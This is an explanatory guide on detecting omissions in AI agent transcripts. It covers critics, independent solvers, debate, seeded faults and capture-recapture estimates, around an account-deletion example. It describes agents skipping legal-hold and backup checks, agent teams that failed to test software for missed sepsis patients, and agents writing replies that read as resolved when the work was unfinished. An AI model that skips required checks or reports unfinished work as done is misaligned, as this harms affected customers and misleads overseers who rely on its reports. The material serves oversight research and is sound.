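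Repeated criticism can therefore improve a piece of work without making it more complete. If L is a list of steps and W the wrong steps that the critic challenges, one round of purely subtractive review gives:

L after review = L ∖ W

The list is now more accurate, but it still has all the same omissions. For example, a critic of the deletion run might object that the row count was weak, and the agent might replace it with a better one. After three such rounds, the count would be excellent, but nobody would have looked at the hold register.

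Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that wrote school test questions and reviewed its own answer keys. The errors in those keys included 316 omissions and 33 wrong entries, and omissions increased over successive reviews. The evidence is weak because an automated grader classified the errors, and it repeated its own "fail" verdicts on such questions only 25% of the time.

#### When reasoning helps

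Reasoning before answering can close the gap between listing words and judging them one at a time, if the model has a short rule to apply. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.673 (F1) when it listed the words that satisfied a rule and 0.932 when it judged the words one at a time. With reasoning, it scored 0.976 and 0.984. Claude Opus 4.8's listing score rose from 0.881 to 0.964 with reasoning. A model that reasons can go through the candidates and apply the rule to each one.

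Reasoning helped less reliably when the models had to work out the requirements themselves by writing tests for a program from its description. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.650 to 0.864, still below the 0.960 it scored at judging finished programs. GPT-5.1 did not improve. All of these results come from models writing a list or a set of tests, so they don't show whether reasoning would help a critic catch more planted omissions.

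The deletion task contains both kinds of requirement. A critic can go through the company's procedure clause by clause, but no short rule covers every reason a company might need to keep an account.

Sometimes a reviewer can avoid this by asking for a rule instead of a list. When Chen and colleagues let models express a word rule as a short program, the programs selected the right words almost perfectly (0.978 to 0.999). For the deletion, the reviewer could ask the second agent for a query that finds every table containing a customer number, run it, and compare the result with the tables in the log. This would find the balance ledger and the app's usage records if they are in the same database, but it would miss a hold register that the legal team keeps in a spreadsheet. The reviewer should also read the query, because the models in that study only had to restate a rule already in the prompt.

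#### Critics as help for human reviewers

A critic model can help human reviewers even if it misses many omissions. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The study measured only bugs in code, so it doesn't show how well a critic would notice that an agent skipped a step.

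Invented faults are a greater problem with omissions than with fabrications. When Fox and colleagues had a panel of models check suspected faults in clinical notes, the panel upheld 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. At that rate, someone would have to read about 16 reported omissions to find one the panel upheld, compared with about four reported fabrications. The panel may also have rejected some real omissions, because it also had difficulty with missing text.

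Models also invent requirements. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 without reasoning wrote tests that accepted only 44.1% of the correct programs. Many of the tests in that study required something that wasn't in the description or expected the wrong output. A critic reviewing the deletion run could similarly object that no second administrator approved it, even though the company doesn't require a second approval.

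The person who reads the critic's report must therefore check whether the agent took each step the critic lists and whether a sound run needed it. The reader can check the first in the log, but the second requires the procedure or somebody who knows the business. For each step, the critic should therefore cite the clause that requires it or the harm that skipping it could cause.

### An independent solver

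An independent solver doesn't read the first agent's steps, so they can't shape its idea of what the task involves. For the account deletion:

1. The reviewer gives the solver the original instruction, the same documents and read-only access to a copy of the data from before the deletion. The transcript, the self-report and the reviewer's own suspicions stay hidden.
2. The solver prepares the deletion but stops before carrying it out. It records which accounts it would delete, what it checked and what it would ask the user.
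3. The reviewer lists the sources, checks, risks and questions in each run.
4. The reviewer turns every item that only the solver covered into a closed check on the first run.
5. The reviewer compares the two selections of accounts and examines those that only one agent chose.

Step 4 examines what the solver covered and the first agent did not. This follows the definition of an omission, but replaces the reference list with the solver's work, which is less reliable. The solver may have done something unnecessary or found another sound way to do the task. It may also have left out things that the first agent covered.

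Step 5 can reveal an omission that neither agent wrote about. Suppose the solver measures inactivity by orders instead of web logins and selects 1,310 accounts, all of them among the first agent's 1,840. The reviewer looks at the 530 that only the first agent selected and finds that most of them ordered something through the app. The reviewer has discovered the app-only customers without having thought of them beforehand, which no closed check would have allowed.

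Agreement is much less informative. If both agents use web logins, both will select 1,840 accounts, and the matching totals will look like confirmation.

The solver's weakness is that it has to come up with the considerations itself, which Chen and colleagues found harder for models than judging one that somebody else has named. They also collected ten answers from a model and had the same model judge each suggestion and remove the bad ones, but the final lists were not consistently better than a single attempt. The answers still missed too much, and the model judged its own doubtful suggestions poorly.

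For the deletion, a person should therefore use the hold register and the finance ledger to decide which of the solver's items mattered. A second run also costs roughly as much as the first, so it makes most sense for irreversible work, before the first agent acts.

### A debate before a human judge

In a debate, one agent attacks the run and another defends it:

1. The opponent reads the task and the transcript, names one omission and explains why it matters.
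2. The defender either cites the tool call that covers it or argues that a sound run didn't need it.
3. Each side gets one more reply.
4. A person who can consult the log and the company's systems decides whether the item is present, absent or unclear, and whether the task required it.
5. The opponent names the next omission.

In the account deletion example, the opponent might first raise the issue of legal holds. The defender could reply that the customer table has a column for holds and that it was empty. The opponent might then point out that the agent never checked whether the legal team uses that column. The judge can settle this by calling the legal team, but wouldn't have known to call after reading only the opponent's first complaint.

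The defender mainly exposes invented faults. If the opponent complains that no second administrator approved the deletion, the defender can ask which rule requires such approval. The judge also doesn't have to search the whole log, because each side has to cite the calls it relies on.

In a 2024 reading-comprehension experiment, two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a human judge could read only the parts of the story they quoted. Judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. However, the story contained the evidence, and each judge had two answers to choose between. In a debate about an omission, the opponent first has to think of the missing item, such as the 30 days' notice, or it won't come up in the debate.

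A weak opponent could even do harm. Assigned devil's advocates sometimes make people more confident in their original view, and a judge who watches the defender rebut five poor objections may react the same way. The judge should record a verdict on each item and should not treat the number of failed objections as evidence that the run was complete.

### Shared blind spots

All three arrangements work best if the second agent overlooks different things from the first. Let m₁ be the share of necessary items that the first agent omits, m₂ the share that the second agent misses, and r the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, the misses are unrelated, and higher values mean that the two agents tend to miss the same items. The share that both miss is:

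both miss = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose the first agent omits 30% of the necessary items. These are the results for three possible second agents, with invented figures:

| Second agent | Misses on its own | r | Both miss | Share of the first agent's omissions it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, with unrelated misses | 30% | 0 | 9.0% | 70% |
| Equally good, but similar | 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
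| Weaker, but different | 40% | 0.1 | 14.2% | 53% |

If the two agents' misses are moderately correlated, the second agent catches only half as many of the first agent's omissions as it would if their misses were independent. The weaker model is the better second agent here because more of its misses fall on items that the first agent covered.

Repeated attempts by one model can find and miss the same things. In Chen and colleagues' test, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters found 34% of the right entries in a single attempt. Ten unrelated attempts at that rate would together have found 98% (1 − 0.66¹⁰), but the model's ten attempts found 54.8%. The comparison is rough because the ten attempts used a more random setting than the single one, but that is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall. The model presumably found some entries almost every time and others almost never. Running the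 same agent ten times on the deletion task could likewise produce ten runs that never mention legal holds.

Models from the same family may also share assumptions. Chen and colleagues took tests written by a Qwen model and kept only those that accepted a known correct solution. These tests rejected 1.0% of the other correct programs written by Qwen models, but 6.4% of those written by models from other families. A critic from the same family as the first agent might therefore be too quick to accept a familiar way of doing the task.

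### What different models, information and roles change

Choosing a model from another company is the simplest way to reduce shared blind spots, but the two models may still miss the same things. *IatroBench* (2026) scored the harm from omissions in six models' medical answers, on a scale where an empty answer counted as 4. The models' averages ranged from 0.79 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.28, and four of the six scored below 0.5 for harm from what they did say. Omissions were therefore common across companies, but the averages don't show whether the models omitted the same things.

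*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that a model's apparent safety changes when the judge is a model from the same provider, and also when the raters are human. A team that uses one company's models for both the work and the review should have people check a sample of the reviewer's verdicts.

Giving the second agent different information may help more than using a different model. With an inventory of the company's data systems, even a copy of the first agent might notice the app. The reviewer can also give each critic different material, such as the legal department's policies for one and the last year's customer complaints for another.

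Giving a critic a specific role can help, but it can also make the critic leave out problems it would otherwise report. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) found that models given a narrow instruction left out safety-critical signals that they had reported when asked an open question. A critic told to check the selection query may therefore not mention legal holds, even if it would have done so when asked "What could go wrong here?" Each specialised critic should also get an open question, preferably in a separate conversation so that the narrow task doesn't affect the answer.

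#### Who is responsible for the whole run

Adding reviewers can also leave nobody responsible for the work as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs under a limit. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

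Software built by teams of agents usually caught fewer cases than software built by a single agent. The share caught was about 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7. The gaps were only 1 and 5 points for two older or smaller models.

Much of the difference came from omitted tests. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished system on real patient data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. Across models, single agents led teams by 24.1 points, and the lead shrank to 3.9 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it. Another model identified these behaviours from the transcripts, so the analysis depends on that model's accuracy. On a second task,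 recommending news articles, the same behaviours explained less of the gap.

Mutual criticism did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers for each programmer, programmers who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everyone. They then repeated all three arrangements with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, but the added instructions did not reliably close the gap either.

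Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better, though the results varied across models. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any part of it. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a written safety specification that everyone received. The specification alone did not make agents test the system more often.

The experiment used only Claude models and measured the safety of what the teams built, so it doesn't show how well critics review finished transcripts. But a company could easily repeat the teams' mistake. One critic might approve the selection query, another the delete command, and a third the row count, while nobody asks whether the company was allowed to delete the accounts. One reviewer, human or model, should therefore hold the reference list for the whole run, with the authority to query any system and to stop the deletion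 until the legal team answers.

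## Grading flagged absences and estimating how many were missed

By this stage, the reviewer of the account deletion may have a dozen absences flagged using a reference list, a critic and an independent solver. Some are serious errors and others aren't errors. Even after sorting them, the reviewer doesn't know how many omissions remain unflagged.

### Is the absence an error?

Four questions settle most cases:

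1. Did the task require the item? The requirement can come from a written rule, the law or the plain purpose of the task. A critic's preference is not enough.
2. Did somebody or something else handle it? The legal team might have removed held accounts from the table before anyone gave the agent its instructions.
3. Could it have changed what the agent did? A check matters only if at least one possible result would have called for a different action.
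4. How bad could the result have been? This depends mainly on how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it.

If the task didn't require the item, if someone else had handled it or if it couldn't have changed anything, its absence is not an error. The reviewer then grades only what is left. With some invented answers, five of the flags might come out like this:

| Flagged absence | Did the task require it? | Did anyone else handle it? | Could it have changed the action? | Grade |
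|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the legal-hold register | Yes, by law | No | Yes, the agent should have kept held accounts | Critical: destroyed evidence |
| Test that a backup restores | Yes, by the procedure | No, a nightly job copies the data but never tests the copy | Yes, a failed test should have stopped the deletion | Critical: permanent loss |
| Activity in the app | Yes, "inactive" implies it | No | Yes | Serious: active customers lose their accounts |
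| Removal of copies in other systems | Yes | Yes, an automatic job does it overnight | | Not an error |
| A second administrator's approval | No | | | Not an error |

The third question is what the item *could* have changed. Suppose somebody now checks the hold register and finds none of the 1,840 accounts there. The check would have changed nothing, but the agent couldn't have known that, so skipping it was still an error. The reviewer should record the error and the damage separately, because the company needs to know about the error to improve the agent's instructions and about the damage to decide whom to compensate.

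The copies in other systems are harder to grade. If the agent didn't know about the overnight job, the run was sound only by luck, and the same agent will leave copies behind at a company that has no such job. "Not an error" is the right grade for this run, but the item probably still belongs on the checklist.

### Two biases in grading

People find it hard to ignore how things turned out, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known events and told some of them how each event had ended. He asked them to judge how likely each possible ending was as if they didn't know, but they still rated the ending they had heard as more likely than people who hadn't heard it did. Baron and Hershey (1988) point out that anyone who evaluates a decision afterwards may have information that the decision maker lacked, including the outcome.

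The missing hold check will look like something any competent agent would have thought of if a court has just demanded a deleted customer's records, but it may look like a technicality if nobody has complained. The grader should therefore see the task, the company's rules and the systems as they stood before the first deletion, and learn what happened afterward only after recording the grade.

A second bias makes omissions look less serious than acts. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) had people compare harmful acts with harmful omissions that had the same intentions and consequences. In one scenario, a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper either recommends a salad dressing that contains it or says nothing while the opponent chooses it. Participants often rated the harmful omission as less immoral than the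 act, or as a less bad decision. Participants who gave these ratings also tended to think that omissions don't cause outcomes.

In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020), Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated one of these experiments with 313 people and got the same result. Participants judged harm through action to be more immoral than harm through inaction and assigned more responsibility for it, with differences of at least 0.45 standard deviations.

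These participants were judging people's morals, so the bias may be weaker when someone grades a machine's work. A reviewer can test for it by rewording the omission as the act it led to. For example, "The agent did not check the hold register" becomes "The agent deleted 1,840 accounts without knowing whether a court order protected them." If the reviewer is inclined to grade the second version more harshly, the wording is affecting the judgment.

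The two biases push in opposite directions, but they don't reliably cancel out. Hindsight makes an omission look worse only when the reviewer knows of some harm, and most uncaught omissions have no known harm yet. Reviewers are therefore most likely to grade these omissions too leniently.

A written severity rubric makes grades more consistent. For the deletion, it might define "critical" as illegal or irreversible harm, "serious" as harm the company can repair at a noticeable cost, and "minor" as anything less. Fox and colleagues found that two models barely agreed on the severity of clinical facts without a rubric (Cohen's kappa of 0.177) and agreed fairly well with one (0.662), although the two comparisons used different pairs of models and different facts. Consistent grades can still be wrong, because if the rubric omits legal duties, everyone who follows it will undergrade the missing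 hold check.

### Planting omissions to test the review

Grades describe only the omissions that someone found. To learn what share of omissions a review catches, a team can plant some and count:

1. Take a sound run. Suppose that in one such run of the deletion task, the agent queried the hold register, found 12 held accounts and deleted the other 1,828.
2. Remove one item completely. For the hold check, this means the query, its result, any reasoning about it and the sentence in the self-report that mentions it.
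3. Make the rest consistent. The delete command no longer excludes 12 accounts, so every later total has to change from 1,828 to 1,840. It is safest to run the edited list of actions in a sandbox and let the systems produce the results.
4. Have somebody else confirm that the item is really gone. Nearly half of Fox and colleagues' attempts to remove a fact completely failed verification.
5. Mix the altered transcripts into ordinary review work without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Give the unaltered versions to other reviewers, to measure false alarms.
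6. Count a catch only if the reviewer names the planted omission. A reviewer who flags the run because of a clumsy query has not noticed the missing hold check.
7. Take the altered transcripts out before anyone acts on them.

If reviewers catch 14 of 40 seeded omissions, the detection rate is 35%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 50%. Forty seeds are enough to show that a review misses a lot, but too few to tell whether a new checklist raised detection from 35% to 45%. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 350 seeds. Splitting 40 seeds evenly among four kinds of omission leaves ten of each, which is enough to notice a kind that reviewers never catch, but not much more.

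Seeds also give an estimate of the real omissions. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace the idea to a 1972 proposal by Mills for software testing. If reviewers catch real omissions at the same rate as seeded ones, then:

estimated real omissions = real omissions found × seeds planted / seeds found

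Suppose the reviewers who found 14 of the 40 seeds also found 7 real omissions in the same batch. The estimated total is then 7 × 40 / 14 = 20 real omissions, so the reviewers missed about 13. The ends of the interval for the detection rate give totals of 14 and 32, and this range doesn't include the chance variation in how many real omissions the reviewers found.

### A seeding experiment with 400 runs

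Mohammadi's simulated support desk is a careful example of this method. Its 400 runs are 100 correct ones and 50 for each of six planted faults, several of which leave out a required step. The desk's software issues a refund whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, as many real payment systems would. A program planted each fault by editing one step and replaying the run, so nobody had to write the later results by hand.

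Four of the six faults leave the closing message unchanged. The model that read only the request and that message flagged 34% to 76% of runs with these faults, but its paired difference was zero. Its flags depended on the kind of case. Among correct runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds but none of the 50 in which the agent rightly passed an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request to a person. Faults planted in refund cases therefore seemed easier to detect.

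When Mohammadi reran the same prompt two months later on newer software, the detection rate on those four faults fell to between 20% and 26%. The paired difference was still zero because the judge had never actually detected these faults, but the detection rate alone would have suggested that the judge had become much worse.

The same model did far better when it was given the whole transcript and told to check each step. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs, so its paired difference was 1. With only 100 correct runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

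Mohammadi then separated the effect of seeing the steps from the effect of the instruction. A model that saw every step, but was told to judge only the closing message, reached a paired difference of 0.69. It still caught every refund issued without the eligibility check, but it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. To catch faults like these, a critic therefore needs both the full log and an instruction to go through it.

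Mohammadi's fifth type of fault was an invented promise added to the closing message, using one of four fixed sentences. The step-checking model caught one of the sentences all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 appearances. The overall detection rate of 18% therefore mostly reflects how often the easy sentence came up. A team that plants the same missing hold check 40 times could get a similarly misleading rate, so it should vary both the omissions and the tasks.

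### Do seeded omissions resemble real ones?

The estimate of 20 real omissions assumes that reviewers find planted and real omissions equally often. Briand and colleagues report an objection from 1984 that seeded software defects are much easier to find than real ones. If that holds for omissions, 35% is too high a detection rate for real omissions, and the estimate of 20 is too low.

In Mohammadi's experiment, a real agent handled 60 support cases, and 13 of its runs were faulty according to the rules and the outcome. All 13 had stopped too early, which was also one of the planted faults. The step-checking model flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops but only 6 of the 13 natural ones. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that read like a resolution. The planted early stops ended with a promise to get back to the customer, an obvious clue that the work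 was unfinished.

The apparent advantage of checking each step also disappeared on these natural runs. The step-checking model flagged 46% of the faulty runs and 9% of the rest, a difference of about 38 percentage points. The model that read only the request and reply flagged 85% of the faulty runs and 38% of the rest, a difference of about 46 points. There were only 13 faulty runs, too few to show which was better, and the same model both drove the agent and judged it. The step-checking model also flagged four runs that weren't counted as faulty, but each contained a repeated action, so these may not be false alarms. Still, near-perfect results on planted faults don't guarantee good results on an agent's own mistakes.

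A team can make seeds more realistic by copying omissions that earlier reviews missed and somebody discovered later. It can also let the agent produce the omission. The team runs the deletion once with a line about legal holds in the instructions and several times without it, then keeps a run in which the agent never checks for holds. The agent wrote all the reasoning in that transcript without considering holds, so there are no edits for reviewers to notice. Reviewers should see the same instructions with both runs, because the extra line would otherwise reveal the answer. Mohammadi didn't test either approach.

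### Comparing what two reviewers found

A team can also estimate the number of missed omissions without planting any. Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and later catch more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish. Software teams have used this method, called capture-recapture, since the 1970s, with two testers in place of two catches.

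Suppose two people review the deletion transcript separately. The first finds 6 omissions and the second finds 5, with 3 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's omissions, so a reasonable guess is that the second reviewer finds about half of all of them. Five would then be half of 10. In general, with n₁ and n₂ for the two counts and m for the number in common:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 6 × 5 / 3 = 10

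Together the reviewers saw 6 + 5 − 3 = 8, which leaves about 2 unseen.

With numbers this small, one item makes a big difference. If the reviewers had only 2 omissions in common, the estimate would be 15. If they had 4, it would be 7.5. A variant by Chapman corrects for small samples and still gives an answer when the reviewers have nothing in common:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 7 × 6 / 4 − 1 = 9.5

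Before estimating how many omissions were missed, the reviewers should drop flags that aren't errors. If each reviewer flags different non-errors, their lists overlap less and the estimate comes out too high. Somebody also has to match items that the reviewers described differently. For example, "no backup test" and "nobody could have undone the deletion" may or may not be the same omission, and counting them separately would raise the estimate.

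#### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula relies on the two reviewers' finds being independent. The previous section explained why similar models miss the same things, and the same goes for people with similar training. Suppose the transcript really has 20 omissions, each reviewer finds 10, and the correlation between their finds is 0.4. They will have about 7 in common instead of 5:

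estimated total = 10 × 10 / 7 ≈ 14

The reviewers have seen 13 omissions, so one appears to be left, when there are actually seven. In the extreme case, an omission that neither reviewer could have thought of doesn't affect any number in the formula.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for AI reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones six AI review systems caught. The correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. With two runs of one model, the formula's estimate of missed absences would be close to zero.

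Even independent reviewers will produce a low estimate if some omissions are easy to notice and others are hard. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated thousands of reviews of documents with 30 defects. When all the defects were easy and both inspectors had average ability, Chapman's estimate of the total was typically only 3% too low. When 20 of the 30 were hard, it was typically 57% too low. In the second case, a pair of inspectors would find about 9 defects and estimate a total of 13.

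El-Emam and Laitenberger argue that an inaccurate estimate of the number of defects can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a company wants its reviews to find at least 57% of defects, and two inspectors find 20 out of 30. If the estimate is 20% too low, the inspectors will think there were 24 defects and that they found 83% of them. They will accept the document, which is correct, because they really found 67%. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, Chapman's estimate generally led to better decisions than never reviewing anything twice.

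But when most defects are hard to find, the estimate is too low. The inspectors who found 9 defects and estimated a total of 13 would believe they had found 69% and accept the document, although 21 of its 30 defects remained. Agent transcripts probably resemble this case, because a few omissions violate a written procedure and many others depend on knowledge that appears nowhere in the task.

Briand and colleagues tested the method on real inspections, using the NASA data from the experiments on assigned viewpoints. They formed every possible team of two to six inspectors and compared each team's estimate with the known number of defects in the document. Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the formula was satisfactory, because some were typically off by more than 20% and the others occasionally produced enormous overestimates. For four or more inspectors,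 Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

#### When the estimate is too high

Specialists cause the opposite error. A lawyer and a database administrator who review the deletion might each find 4 omissions but have only 1 in common, because they were looking for different things. The formula gives 16, although the 7 they found between them may be all there are. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found this pattern in reviews of scientific papers, where human reviewers and AI systems flagged largely different paragraphs.

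Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, clarify what the comparison can establish. If one reviewer's finding an item makes the other at least as likely to find it, among the items that both could have reported, then the usual calculation gives a *minimum* for the number missed:

missed ≥ (found only by the first) × (found only by the second) / (found by both)

For the two reviewers of the deletion, the bound is 3 × 2 / 3 = 2, the same number of unseen omissions as before. This means they missed at least two more, subject to sampling error. When reviewers are specialists, Chang and Zhang recommend applying the bound only within one specialism. The company could ask two lawyers to compare their lists, and separately ask two administrators to do the same.

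Their own example shows that agreement between reviewers proves little. Three AI reviewers pick out 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of them. From these numbers alone, the AI reviewers might have found every acceptable paper or as few as 13% of them. But each reviewer found 30 of the 120 that neither of the others did, which suggests that all three missed many more. The calculation gives at least 150 missed papers, so the reviewers found at most 44% of the acceptable ones. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would add no more than about 30.

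### How many flags are real

A team that runs hundreds of agents can't give every transcript two human reviewers, a premortem and 20 re-runs. It needs a quick first pass to choose which transcripts get these methods. How useful that pass is depends on the base rate, the share of transcripts that have an omission.

Fox and colleagues' two methods for clinical notes give realistic figures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts have an important omission. The pipeline, with 24.6% detection and 2.7% false alarms, produces about 25 true flags and 24 false ones. The single prompt, with 36.9% detection and 6.2% false alarms, produces about 37 true flags and 56 false ones. Switching to the single prompt therefore adds 12 real omissions and about 32 false flags. The same two methods look very different when omissions are rarer or more common:

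| Flawed texts in 1,000 | Pipeline: true flags | Pipeline: false flags | Single prompt: true flags | Single prompt: false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 26 | 7 | 61 |
| 100 | 25 | 24 | 37 | 56 |
| 300 | 74 | 19 | 111 | 43 |

When only 20 texts are flawed, about five in six of the pipeline's flags are false. Its false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from 3 flags on 112 clean notes. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 8%, so the 24 false flags could be anywhere from 8 to 68. Mohammadi does a similar calculation for the step-checking model at a base rate of 5%. All of that model's flags are real if its false-alarm rate is zero, but only 55% are real if the rate is at its upper limit of 3.6%. For the model that read only the request and reply, 9% of flags are real.

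The texts without a flag matter more. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the share of them that are flawed:

flawed share without a flag = base rate × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − share flagged)

Of the texts the pipeline doesn't flag, 7.9% are flawed (0.10 × 0.754 / 0.951). For the single prompt, the figure is 7.0%. Because 10% of all the texts are flawed, passing either check is weak evidence that a text is complete. A team that used the pipeline and treated unflagged transcripts as approved would let through about 75 of the 100 flawed ones.

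### Choosing which transcripts get the expensive methods

A flag raises the chance of an omission from 10% to about 50% with the pipeline, so flagged transcripts are an obvious place to start. But the possible harm matters as much as the flag. A full review is worth its cost if:

chance of an omission × chance that the review finds it × loss it would prevent > cost of the review

Suppose a full review costs $100 and finds 60% of omissions. It pays for itself if the omission would cost more than about $330 in a flagged transcript, or about $2,100 in an unflagged one. These prices are invented, but they show why the account deletion should get a full review even without a flag. A single destroyed record in a lawsuit could cost far more than $2,100. A run in which an agent tidied a shared calendar might not be worth a $100 review even with a flag.

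Runs with irreversible effects should therefore get a full review regardless of the lightweight check's result, and before the agent acts if possible. The flags are most useful for choosing which of the remaining transcripts to review. A reviewer can first search the log of a flagged run for the item reported missing, and can dismiss many false flags this way in a minute or two. The team can reserve re-runs for omissions that this search doesn't rule out and that are likely to recur.

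The team should also review a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. Chang and Zhang show that this is the only way to estimate how much a screening system missed without assuming anything about how its reviewers behave. They also show that adding AI reviewers doesn't reduce the sample size needed. In their example, experts would have to judge 192 of the 800 rejected papers to estimate the number missed to within 5% of the whole collection.

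Suppose the team reviews 100 of the 951 unflagged transcripts and finds omissions in 8. The 95% interval for the true share is about 4% to 15%, or roughly 40 to 140 of the unflagged transcripts. The range is wide, but even its low end would mean the initial check missed about 40 flawed transcripts. The sample also helps the team estimate the base rate of omissions, which it would otherwise have to guess.

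There is a tempting shortcut for the base rate, which is to work backwards from the number of flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With 49 flags in 1,000, this correctly gives a base rate of about 10% for the pipeline. But if the true false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 2.7%, the same 49 flags would imply a base rate of about 4%. The random sample doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate, so it is worth the extra work.

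The estimate depends on who reviews the sample. If the reviewers catch only 60% of the omissions in it, finding 8 flawed transcripts suggests that there are about 13. A larger sample doesn't help with omissions that none of the reviewers would think of, such as the 30 days' notice.
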